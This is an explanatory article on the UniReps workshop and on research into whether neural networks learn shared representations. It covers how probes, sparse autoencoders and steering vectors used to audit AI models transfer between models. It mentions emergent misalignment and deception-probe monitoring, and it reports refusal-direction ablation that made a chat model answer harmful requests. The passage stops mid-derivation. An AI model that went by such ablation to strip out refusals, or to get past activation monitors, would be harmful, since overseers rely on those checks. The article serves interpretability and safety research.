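# UniReps research and its bearing on interpretability and AI safety

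## What is UniReps, and why does it matter to people who inspect AI models?

UniReps, short for Unifying Representations in Neural Models, is a workshop series at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. It focuses on similarities in how different neural networks, and different brains, represent the same things. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Two networks trained separately on similar material often come to organise it internally in similar ways. *Preface of UniReps* (Fumero, Dominé and colleagues, 2023) compares this to two people exposed to the same stimulus. In both cases the internal patterns differ in detail, but a fairly simple transformation can sometimes turn one into the other.

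The regularity also matters to people who inspect AI models for dangerous behaviour, because it bears on whether a finding about one model holds for another. The workshop's organisers seldom mention this reason.

UniReps' 2025 *Call For Papers* divides the subject into when, why and what for. "When" covers the conditions under which similar representations appear and how to measure their similarity. "Why" covers causes, such as how learning unfolds, or whether the data and the task allow only one good representation. "What for" covers uses: merging the weights of several models into one, stitching the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and transferring knowledge between models.

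This matters to researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science, and the 2023 speakers came from all three fields. Simon Kornblith of Google DeepMind had proposed a well-known score for comparing two networks, Andrew Saxe of University College London studies the theory of learning in brains and machines, and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton works on human cognition.

### Three editions and plans for a fourth

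The workshop has met three times, and it has grown.

| Edition | Attendance | Submissions | Proceedings papers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 15 December 2023 | 800 in person, 50 online | – | 24 | 156 |
| Vancouver, 14 December 2024 | over 1,000 | 106 | 24 | 181 |
| San Diego, 6 December 2025 | – | 205 | 30 | 281 |

Fumero and colleagues gave the attendance for 2023 but no submission count. The submission figures come from the organisers' award announcements, UniReps (2024) and UniReps (2025). For 2024 the organisers reported 25 proceedings papers, but PMLR's *Proceedings of UniReps* (2024) contains 24 papers and a preface, so they probably counted the preface.

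Proceedings papers are a minority of what the workshop accepts. In 2025 the organisers also accepted 88 extended abstracts, 15 posters of papers from other conferences and 7 blog posts. Including proceedings papers, they accepted 140 of 205 submissions, or about two-thirds. Extended abstracts are at most four pages long, are not included in the published volume, and are meant for early results, negative findings and opinion. Acceptance at UniReps is therefore a weaker signal than acceptance at the main conference, especially for an extended abstract.

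In May 2026, the organisers announced plans for another edition at NeurIPS 2026 and asked for reviewers (UniReps, *Call for Program Committee*, 2026). It does not seem to be happening, as UniReps is not among the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted from 454 valid proposals. NeurIPS calls the list preliminary, and the workshops don't run until 11 to 13 December, but a late addition looks improbable. It is unclear whether NeurIPS turned down a proposal or the organisers never completed one. The community has stayed active online. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, scheduled a joint speaker session with UniReps for July and announced another for 27 August.

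### How much of it is about safety

Going by its stated aims, UniReps matters little to people who inspect AI models. The 2025 home page, *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (UniReps, 2025), gives the objective as discussing theory, evidence and practical applications. It names merging, stitching, reuse and work across modalities such as text and images as applications. The organisers came closest to inspectors' concerns in 2024, when Fumero, Lähner and colleagues, in *UniReps*, included a better understanding of large pretrained models among the expected benefits. By contrast, the 2026 programme of Re-Align, a related workshop on representational alignment at another conference, ICLR, explicitly ties the subject to "building safer, steerable models" (Re-Align, 2026).

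By 2025, though, the organisers had added a new topic to the workshop's list, mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by working out which internal parts produce a given behaviour and how. It was missing from the topics in the first call for papers (UniReps, 2023) and in *The 2nd Edition of the Workshop on Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (UniReps, 2024).

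Neel Nanda gave an invited talk at the Vancouver edition on 14 December 2024, titled *Open Problems in Universality: A mechanistic interpretability perspective*. Universality is the hypothesis that different models trained on similar data learn the same features or mechanisms. Whether it holds is the question that most concerns people who inspect models. Nanda works on AI safety and runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, he has come to see mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety.

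Some UniReps papers are relevant to safety, but they are a minority, and much of the research that matters for inspection has appeared elsewhere. Of the 30 papers in PMLR's *UniReps* (2025), three have superposition or sparse autoencoders in the title (both terms are discussed below), and none has AI safety or oversight. Many of the others deal with image generation, retrieval or the brain. Among the extended abstracts, however, an honourable mention in 2025 went to a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly in general.

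### The basic concepts, by way of one sentence

Suppose a language model processes the sentence "The doctor faked the test results." It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then recomputes these lists, mixing in information from earlier words, and the last layer predicts what comes next. The numbers in between are called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares them to neural activity in a brain and says they are about as hard to read.

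The list of numbers at the word "results", halfway through the layers, is the model's **representation** of the sentence up to that point. It is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is in the thousands for a large model. Each entry is, loosely, one neuron.

A **feature** is a property of the input that the network encodes. Here the features might be medicine, past tense and deception. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the usual working assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The more strongly the input has the property, the further $\mathbf{x}$ extends in that direction.

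Inspection would be easy if each neuron stood for one feature. Mostly this isn't so: a single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with one another. The leading explanation is **superposition**, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A small case shows how that is possible and what it costs. Let a network have two neurons and three features to store, and let it point the three directions 120 degrees apart:

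- medicine at $(1,\ 0)$
- past tense at $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- deception at $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$

An input with deception alone gives the vector $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Its reading along the medicine direction is $-0.5$, when it should be 0. This error is called interference, and the network can remove it by treating every negative reading as zero. Three features now fit into two neurons, but the first neuron takes part in all three, so its value alone doesn't reliably show which features are present. The sentence about the doctor has all three features at once, and if they are equally strong, their vectors add up to $(0, 0)$ and the network loses the information.

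Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that any one input has few of them. Real models have much more room than this, because a space of thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

A **probe** is the simplest way to look for a feature. A researcher collects, for example, a thousand sentences, half of which describe a deception, and records $\mathbf{x}$ for each. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, which has a weight for every neuron and a threshold, both chosen so that the weighted sum separates the two halves. The probe can then score a new sentence for deception. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" and said that they work.

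*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes linear probes as useful clues that fall short of an explanation. The probe described above, for instance, detects text *about* deception, such as the doctor sentence. The model isn't deceiving anyone when it reads that sentence, so an inspector would be wrong to treat the probe as a lie detector. The probe might even have learned to detect something that merely accompanies deception in the training sentences, such as a disapproving tone.

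A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is meant to recover the features without a list drawn up in advance, by undoing the packing that superposition produces. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the method back to the study of superposition in toy networks at Anthropic, where the researchers had chosen the true features themselves and could see how the network squeezed them together. The SAE is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. Its first step, in the form that *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses, is

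$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has many more entries than $\mathbf{x}$, one for each feature in a learned dictionary. The second step rebuilds the original activations from those entries:

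$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so it pushes most features to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For the doctor sentence, a good SAE might leave a few dozen features active out of tens of thousands.

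Researchers then look up which other texts activate each of these features and guess a label for it. A feature that looks like "coffee" may respond to something else entirely, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* suggests. The paper treats the relation between learned features and human concepts as an open question. The dictionary also misses a remainder, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which an inspector using the SAE will not see.

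Unlike probes and SAEs, which read activations, a **steering vector** changes them. To make one, a researcher commonly averages the activations over sentences that describe deception, then subtracts the average over comparable honest sentences. Adding a multiple of the difference to $\mathbf{x}$ while the model is writing should push its text towards deception, and subtracting it should push the other way. Researchers can therefore use steering to test a direction as well as to control the model, since moving along a direction that really encodes deception should change behaviour accordingly.

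However, the difference can also include unrelated concepts. If the deceptive sentences happened to mention more doctors than the honest ones, the vector will also partly represent medicine. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* addresses this problem by treating such vectors as composites and using SAEs to separate the parts.

All of this describes a model with fixed weights, but in practice the weights change. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, the base model, on narrower data, such as hospital letters or examples of polite refusals. It changes the weights, so the model may represent the doctor sentence differently afterwards. A probe fitted before fine-tuning might still work, or it might give wrong results without any obvious sign.

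### Whether one audit carries over to the next model

Developers already use these tools on models they are about to release. In February 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model. Its alignment assessment included experiments with SAE features and other interpretability methods. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic included a section on the model's internals, which covered large-scale monitoring of activations and a study of the internal representations behind destructive actions.

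Work of this kind is tied to one model. The deception probe is a list of weights, one per neuron. In a second model trained from a different random start, neuron 17 has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the first, so the probe would return noise if applied there directly. The second model may also have a different number of neurons.

If the second model has learned the same features, auditors may be able to reuse their work by finding a translation between the two models' coordinates. The simplest candidate is an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. With that map, the probe, the labelled dictionary and the steering vectors might also work on the second model, and an audit of the first would be evidence about the second. If the features are different, no translation will help, and auditors must study each new model from scratch.

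The answer could also be mixed, in a way that makes safety work harder. Two models might share features for medicine and past tense, which are common in their training data, but not the rare features that an auditor most wants to find. A similarity measure, which reduces the comparison of two networks to a single score, could still be high.

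## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

It depends on what counts as the same, because researchers use "universality" for at least three different claims. The first is that two models have similar geometry, meaning they place the same inputs close together. In both models, for example, the doctor sentence is near "The surgeon forged the lab report" and far from a recipe. The second is that the models have the same individual features, such as a direction for deception that responds to the same sentences. The third is that they share a mechanism, meaning they compute their answers by the same steps.

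An auditor can reuse a probe on another network only if the two networks share features, and can reuse an explanation of how a network reaches its output only if they share a mechanism. Most published evidence, however, is about the geometry of the networks' representations.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICML rather than UniReps, makes the best-known claim about geometry. It proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if their training data and objectives differ. The name alludes to Plato's cave because, on this view, images and text are shadows of one world, which a good enough model can recover. The paper defines a representation by the similarities between inputs, and convergence means that these similarities become more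 alike across models. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that two models share any particular feature.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they listed the nearest neighbours in each model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that score reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

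"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues for convergence mainly on the grounds that each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that handles many tasks. It acknowledges that narrow systems may not converge, and that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. The argument also gives less reason to expect models to agree on a property that few training tasks depend on.

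### Centred kernel alignment, and what the re-tests found

Neighbour lists discard the distances themselves. A popular score that keeps them is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith popularised. Feed the same inputs to two networks and write their activations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}[K_XK_Y]}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F},\qquad K_X=XX^\top,\quad K_Y=YY^\top.$$

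$K_X$ is the table of inner products between inputs in the first network. The numerator multiplies this table entry by entry with the second network's table and adds up the results. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Take four inputs that one network represents at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A second network has the same four points turned by 45 degrees: $(0.71,0.71)$, $(-0.71,-0.71)$, $(-0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. Turning the points leaves every inner product unchanged, so both networks have the table

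$$K_X=K_Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The numerator is 8 and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt8$, so CKA is exactly 1. The neurons still behave differently. The first neuron of the first network gives $(1,-1,0,0)$ on the four inputs, while its counterpart in the second gives $(0.71,-0.71,-0.71,0.71)$. Their correlation is about 0.71, and no other pairing gives a higher correlation.

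CKA is also easy to inflate. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) identifies two causes, network width and depth. When networks have many neurons relative to the number of test inputs, even unrelated activations get a positive score, roughly in proportion to that ratio. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

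They correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its caption for a cat might be paired with a picture of a bridge, and recomputing the final score many times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.40 and the real score is 0.55, the calibrated score is $(0.55-0.40)/(1-0.40)=0.25$.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the design of Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language model capability rose, the paired models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on local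 neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global scores also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, and concludes that global convergence remains open. The evidence that networks agree about neighbours looks solid, but whether they agree about the whole geometry is unproven either way.

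Auditors would more often compare two language models, which should be easier than comparing text with images, but a raw score can mislead here too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (weights) and found a CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between randomly initialised ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. A CKA of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of shared learning unless one knows the untrained baseline. The trained models may still have learned something in common, since untrained networks may score highly just by passing on similarities already in their inputs.

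### Why a high score can miss a rare property

Suppose the score is free of these problems. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, a paper from the second UniReps workshop, worked out what it then implies for probes. Choose a property and write its value for each input in a vector $\mathbf{z}$. Fit a linear readout of $\mathbf{z}$ to each network, with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, the two readouts output $K_X\mathbf{z}$ and $K_Y\mathbf{z}$, so their agreement is

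$$\mathbf{z}^\top K_XK_Y\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Harvey and colleagues considered the agreement between the two networks' best linear readouts of a property. They proved that averaging this agreement over random properties, whose values on different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, gives $\operatorname{Tr}[K_XK_Y]$, the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the normalised form of this average.

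A CKA score of exactly 1 should reassure an auditor, because the tables are then proportional and every readout agrees. At any lower score, the networks can differ in ways that matter to the auditor. Suppose two networks share ten uncorrelated features of equal strength, and only the first network also encodes deception. Few of the test inputs involve deception, so the deception feature contributes a tenth as much variance as each of the others. CKA is then 0.9995, but a deception probe would work on the first network and fail on the second. Even if deception were as strong as the other ten features, CKA would be 0.95, which most people would take to mean that the networks are nearly identical.

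Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all possible properties. The worst case isn't much help here, because a property with the same value on every input always scores zero. It makes more sense to fix $\mathbf{z}$ in advance as the property of interest, which they mention as an option for testing a specific hypothesis. An auditor can do this only for properties that someone has already thought of and labelled.

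### Matching neurons

The 45-degree example shows that CKA ignores which neuron does what. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, presented at the first UniReps, developed a measure that doesn't. If two networks have the same number of neurons, it pairs them off one to one so as to make their responses as similar as possible. If the numbers differ, it splits neurons between partners. Each of the $N_X$ neurons in the first network has a share $1/N_X$ to give away, and each of the $N_Y$ neurons in the second must receive $1/N_Y$. With $P_{ij}$ for the share that passes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the distance is

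$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ list the two neurons' responses to all the inputs. A companion score replaces the squared distance with the correlation and looks for the maximum. In the example above that score is 0.71, and the distance is 0.77 once each neuron's responses have length one. A distance that allowed rotation would be zero.

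The sharing rule keeps a very wide network from looking similar to every other network. Simpler methods let every neuron take its most similar partner, and a very wide network has a partner for any neuron. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two uncorrelated networks each match a third one perfectly under such a method. Soft matching gives the third network a score of only 0.5 with each.

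They then tested whether neurons line up in practice. They took image classifiers trained from different random starts and gradually rotated the activations of one, and the score fell steadily. The same happened between two architectures and between networks trained on different image collections, so the neurons matched better than chance. A likely reason is that functions such as "set negative values to zero" act on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. In a large language model, though, much of the activity that auditors read is a running total that layers add to without applying such a function, so there is less reason to expect matching neurons there. Even where neurons do match, a neuron usually isn't a feature, because of superposition.

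### Matching features

Superposition can make networks look less alike than they are. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (UniReps 2025), Longon, Klindt and Khosla consider two networks that encode exactly the same features but distribute them across neurons differently. If one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally in each neuron, the best-matched neurons correlate at $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features. If one network pairs its features as (1,2), (3,4) and the other as (2,3), (4,5), the best-matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

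Longon and colleagues tested this in toy networks where they knew the true features. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent 64 features, each present in a tenth of the inputs. Two networks of the same size, trained from different random starts, did pack their shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match was below 0.5. The researchers then trained an SAE on each network and compared SAE features instead of neurons. This raised the soft matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, probably because the two smallest networks had few features in common.

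Results for real networks were more mixed. The authors trained pairs of each of two standard image classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and compared them on 50,000 images. SAEs raised the score at both layers tested in the transformer and at the deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at ResNet50's intermediate layer. In linear regressions from one network to the other, the first network's SAE features generally predicted the second's neurons better than the first's neurons did. Using SAE features for both networks mostly made predictions worse, which the authors attributed to accumulating reconstruction errors. SAE features also predicted human brain responses to images better than the networks' neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer.

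Nobody knows the true features of these larger networks, so, as the authors acknowledge, the SAEs may have created new features instead of finding existing ones. The theoretical point is better supported, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) extends it to linear CKA and linear regression. A middling similarity score could therefore mean either that the models don't share an important feature or that they share all their features but pack them differently.

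*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test for language models. Lan did the work during an internship at an AI safety lab, not as part of UniReps. The team ran the same text through two models and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with it. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose top words had nothing in common, and cases where several features had been matched to the same partner. They then tested whether the directions of the remaining features were related to one another in similar ways in both models.

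By one measure, SVCCA, the middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B learned similar features, scoring 0.70 against 0.009 for random pairings. SVCCA allows one set of directions to be stretched as well as rotated to fit the other. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195 against 0.0004. Some topics matched better than others. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. Features for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia pair but 0.39 between two generations of Gemma, where the result wasn't statistically significant.

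This is evidence that language models share some, but not all, of their features. Typically about 20% of the feature pairs passed the filters. The rest might be features that only one model has, or products of the SAEs, since Lan and colleagues note that SAEs also learn some features specific to the SAE. Both models in each pair used the same tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into pieces), and most pairs were closely related. The Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens of text, too few to learn much about a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens.

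### Numbers, the most favourable case

The strongest claim of universality so far concerns numbers. Language models tend to represent a number $n$ partly through waves such as $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/10)$, which repeat every ten steps and so track the last digit. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found these representations "almost perfectly universal" across model families (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, ICML 2026). In many of their set-ups, one model's number representations could replace another's.

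Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution*, also from outside UniReps, how such a result can mislead. They found the same wave patterns in every system they examined, including simple word embeddings and even a count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained probes to read a number's remainder after division by ten. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer. They stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same data, although its wave pattern was stronger.

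A wave pattern only requires the average positions of numbers ending in 3, 4 and so on to differ. If the numbers within each group scatter widely enough, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that the pattern is necessary for a working probe but doesn't guarantee one. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random draw, the transformer still showed the pattern, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

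The results for large models are mostly encouraging, since probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But numbers are close to the most favourable case, because they are common, have an exact structure, and appear in much the same form in every model's input. These results therefore give little reason to expect a universal representation of deception.

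### The same mechanism?

Models can also share representations and use them differently. Friedman and colleagues studied small transformers trained on an artificial language in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, presented at the first UniReps. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and whether they did depended on which representations the researchers compared. Results from small models on an artificial task can't show how often this happens in large ones, but they show that high similarity scores don't rule it out. *Convergence Without Understanding* found a similar pattern in larger language models, which agreed mostly in how they represented their inputs and much less in how they turned those inputs into answers.

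*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, ICML 2023) gives the clearest look at mechanisms, using networks small enough to reverse-engineer. The networks learned group operations, the simplest of which was addition on a clock face with 113 hours. One method is to turn each number into an angle, add the angles by trigonometry, and choose the answer whose angle fits best. A network can do this at many frequencies, and it combines a few of them so that one answer clearly fits best.

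Four networks with different random starts all learned the task almost perfectly. One relied on frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another on 11, 12 and 18. Frequency 56 was the only one that two of the four networks shared. Each network's few frequencies accounted for at least 95% of the variation in its output. So the networks shared a general method but mostly used different features for it.

Fu and colleagues found a related split in larger transformers, with 300 million parameters, trained only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the model has to process in three-digit chunks, different training methods led to the same representations. When the numbers fit in one chunk, the representations depended on the training method and the random starting weights. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that networks converge because the task limits which solutions work well.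 If a task has several good solutions, chance can determine which one a network learns.

If large models behave like the clock-face networks, an auditor who understood the general method would know what kind of feature to look for in a new model, but would still have to find out which features of that kind it had learned.

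## Can a tool built to inspect one model be used on another?

A tool built to inspect one model often works on a fine-tuned version of that model, and sometimes on a model of a different size from the same family. Results are less consistent between families. In every case, the tool may fail on the properties an auditor most wants to find.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron usually keeps roughly its old role, and an auditor can try the old tool without first translating between the two models' representations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Transfer Across Base and Finetuned LLMs?*, presented at UniReps in 2024, applied a sparse autoencoder trained on Mistral-7B to a version of that model fine-tuned on mathematics, and one trained on Gemma-2b to a version fine-tuned on Python code.

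The study first compared the activations of each pair on the same text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. The SAE transferred better in the more similar pair. The Mistral SAE explained 68% of the variance in the base model's activations and 58% in the mathematics version's. The Gemma SAE explained 97% in the base model's, but its score on the other Gemma model was a large negative number, so its reconstructions there were much worse than guessing the average activation.

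Training on code may not do more damage than training on mathematics. The Gemma coding version was made from the instruction-tuned model, and that extra round of tuning may have caused the damage. SAEs trained on the base Gemma-2b already fail on its chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. But SAEs trained on the base Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B work about as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on those versions, excluding the fewer than 1% of activations that are extremely large. For Mistral, training the existing SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed the errors on these activations too, compared with 800 million tokens for a new SAE.

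Comparing activations therefore looks like an easy first check on whether an old dictionary still applies after fine-tuning. But the UniReps study ran all its models on the text the SAEs were trained on. Fine-tuning presumably changed the models most on mathematics and code, so an auditor should compare activations on those.

How well a tool transfers also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model did about as well on the instruction-tuned version as an SAE trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

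A probe can still work after fine-tuning even when the direction it was trained to detect has moved. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's safety probe, unchanged, to versions of that model fine-tuned on another model's outputs. If the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turns by 60 degrees, the gap between the two groups along the old direction halves, because $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$. As long as the prompts within each group don't scatter much, the probe still ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. Its threshold may now be in the wrong place, but the study's measure, AUC, would not show this because it depends only on the ranking.

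### Old features that respond to new things

An SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well and still mislead an auditor about what the features do. In *Feature Drift* (Findings of EACL, 2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction got 7 to 8% worse, mostly from switching to chat text, with only 2 to 3% from switching models. It was about 9% worse than with SAEs trained on the chat models.

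The set of active features changed more. On roughly 13 to 17% of tokens, the base and chat activations pointed in clearly different directions. On those tokens, the two versions shared only 10 to 50% of their active features.

Galichin and colleagues then studied how the chat version of Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests. They used harmful and harmless instructions to make a steering vector that controls refusal, called the refusal direction. They applied the same base SAE to both versions and listed the 64 features in each whose activity rose most on harmful instructions. Only five features were on both lists.

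To test whether the chat model's list mattered, they combined the directions of its features into an approximation of the refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the model's activations while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, the same as when they removed the true refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the base model's list lowered the share only to about 0.7. When they added the chat list's direction on harmless requests, the model refused about half of them, compared with under 5% for the base list's direction.

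So the chat model's refusals depend heavily on features that were already in the base dictionary, but most of these features had not responded to harmful instructions. If one of them was labelled "formal apologies" in the base model, an auditor who reused that label would see an apology where the feature now helps produce a refusal. If later fine-tuning weakened that link, the auditor couldn't tell from the label or the reconstruction error. The auditor has to check again which texts activate each feature in the new model and what effect removing it has.

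This is one behaviour in one small model. The researchers also had to take the base model's activations after a plain line break and the chat model's after a chat template, so formatting may explain some of the difference between the lists. The 64 features reproduce the refusal direction only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, so fine-tuning may have added something new. Other work they cite found features specific to chat models, including ones for tool use and apologies.

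### How to translate a probe

If two models started from different random weights, the auditor needs a translation first. The usual way to get one is to run the same text through both and fit the affine map that best predicts one model's activations from the other's:

$$\mathbf{h}_B = W\mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{b}.$$

Suppose the auditor has a deception probe for model B with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $c$, and it flags any input that scores above zero. Substituting the map into the score gives

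$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_B + c = \mathbf{w}^\top(W\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{b}) + c = (W^\top\mathbf{w})^\top\mathbf{h}_A + (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{b}+c).$$

The right-hand side is a probe for model A, with weights $W^\top\mathbf{w}$ and constant $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{b}+c$. It needs no labelled examples from model A.

For a case with two neurons, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{w}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top\mathbf{w}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

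The probe on B uses only the first neuron. The map swaps the neurons and doubles their values, so the probe on A must use only the second neuron and double its value. Let $\mathbf{b}=(1,0)$ and $c=-4$, which makes the new constant $-3$. An input with $\mathbf{h}_A=(1,2)$ has $\mathbf{h}_B=(5,2)$. The original probe gives $5-4=1$ on B, and the translated one gives $2\times2-3=1$ on A. Copying the original probe to A without translating it would give $1-4=-3$, and the auditor would miss the deception.

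The same map transfers steering vectors in the opposite direction, from A to B. A steering vector is a difference between two average activations, so the shift $\mathbf{b}$ cancels and $\mathbf{v}_A$ becomes $W\mathbf{v}_A$.

All this holds exactly only if the map is exact, and the map's accuracy depends on the text used to fit it. If none of that text involves deception, the activations may hardly vary along A's deception direction $\mathbf{v}$. Then $W\mathbf{v}$ could be almost anything without making the fit worse.

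*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows how much the text used to fit a map between models can matter. It moved probes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion one and scored them by AUROC (another name for AUC), the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. With a map fitted on 5,000 film reviews, the sentiment probe scored 0.966, but probes for safety concepts scored only 0.52 to 0.60. With a map fitted on safety-related text, the toxicity probe scored 0.902 and the jailbreaking probe 0.941. The safety-related text needed no labels, but someone still had to know which subjects to include, so the method offers less help with dangers nobody has anticipated.

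### Larger and smaller models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved all three kinds of tool between models of different sizes, using pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They fitted their maps on general internet text. Their paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, appeared at the main NeurIPS conference, not at UniReps.

An SAE needs two maps, one down from the large model B to the small model A, $\mathbf{h}_A\approx D\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{p}$, and one back up, $\mathbf{h}_B\approx U\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{q}$. The procedure is to translate B's activations down, apply the small model's SAE, and translate the reconstruction back up. Since both maps are affine, the three steps collapse into a single new SAE for B:

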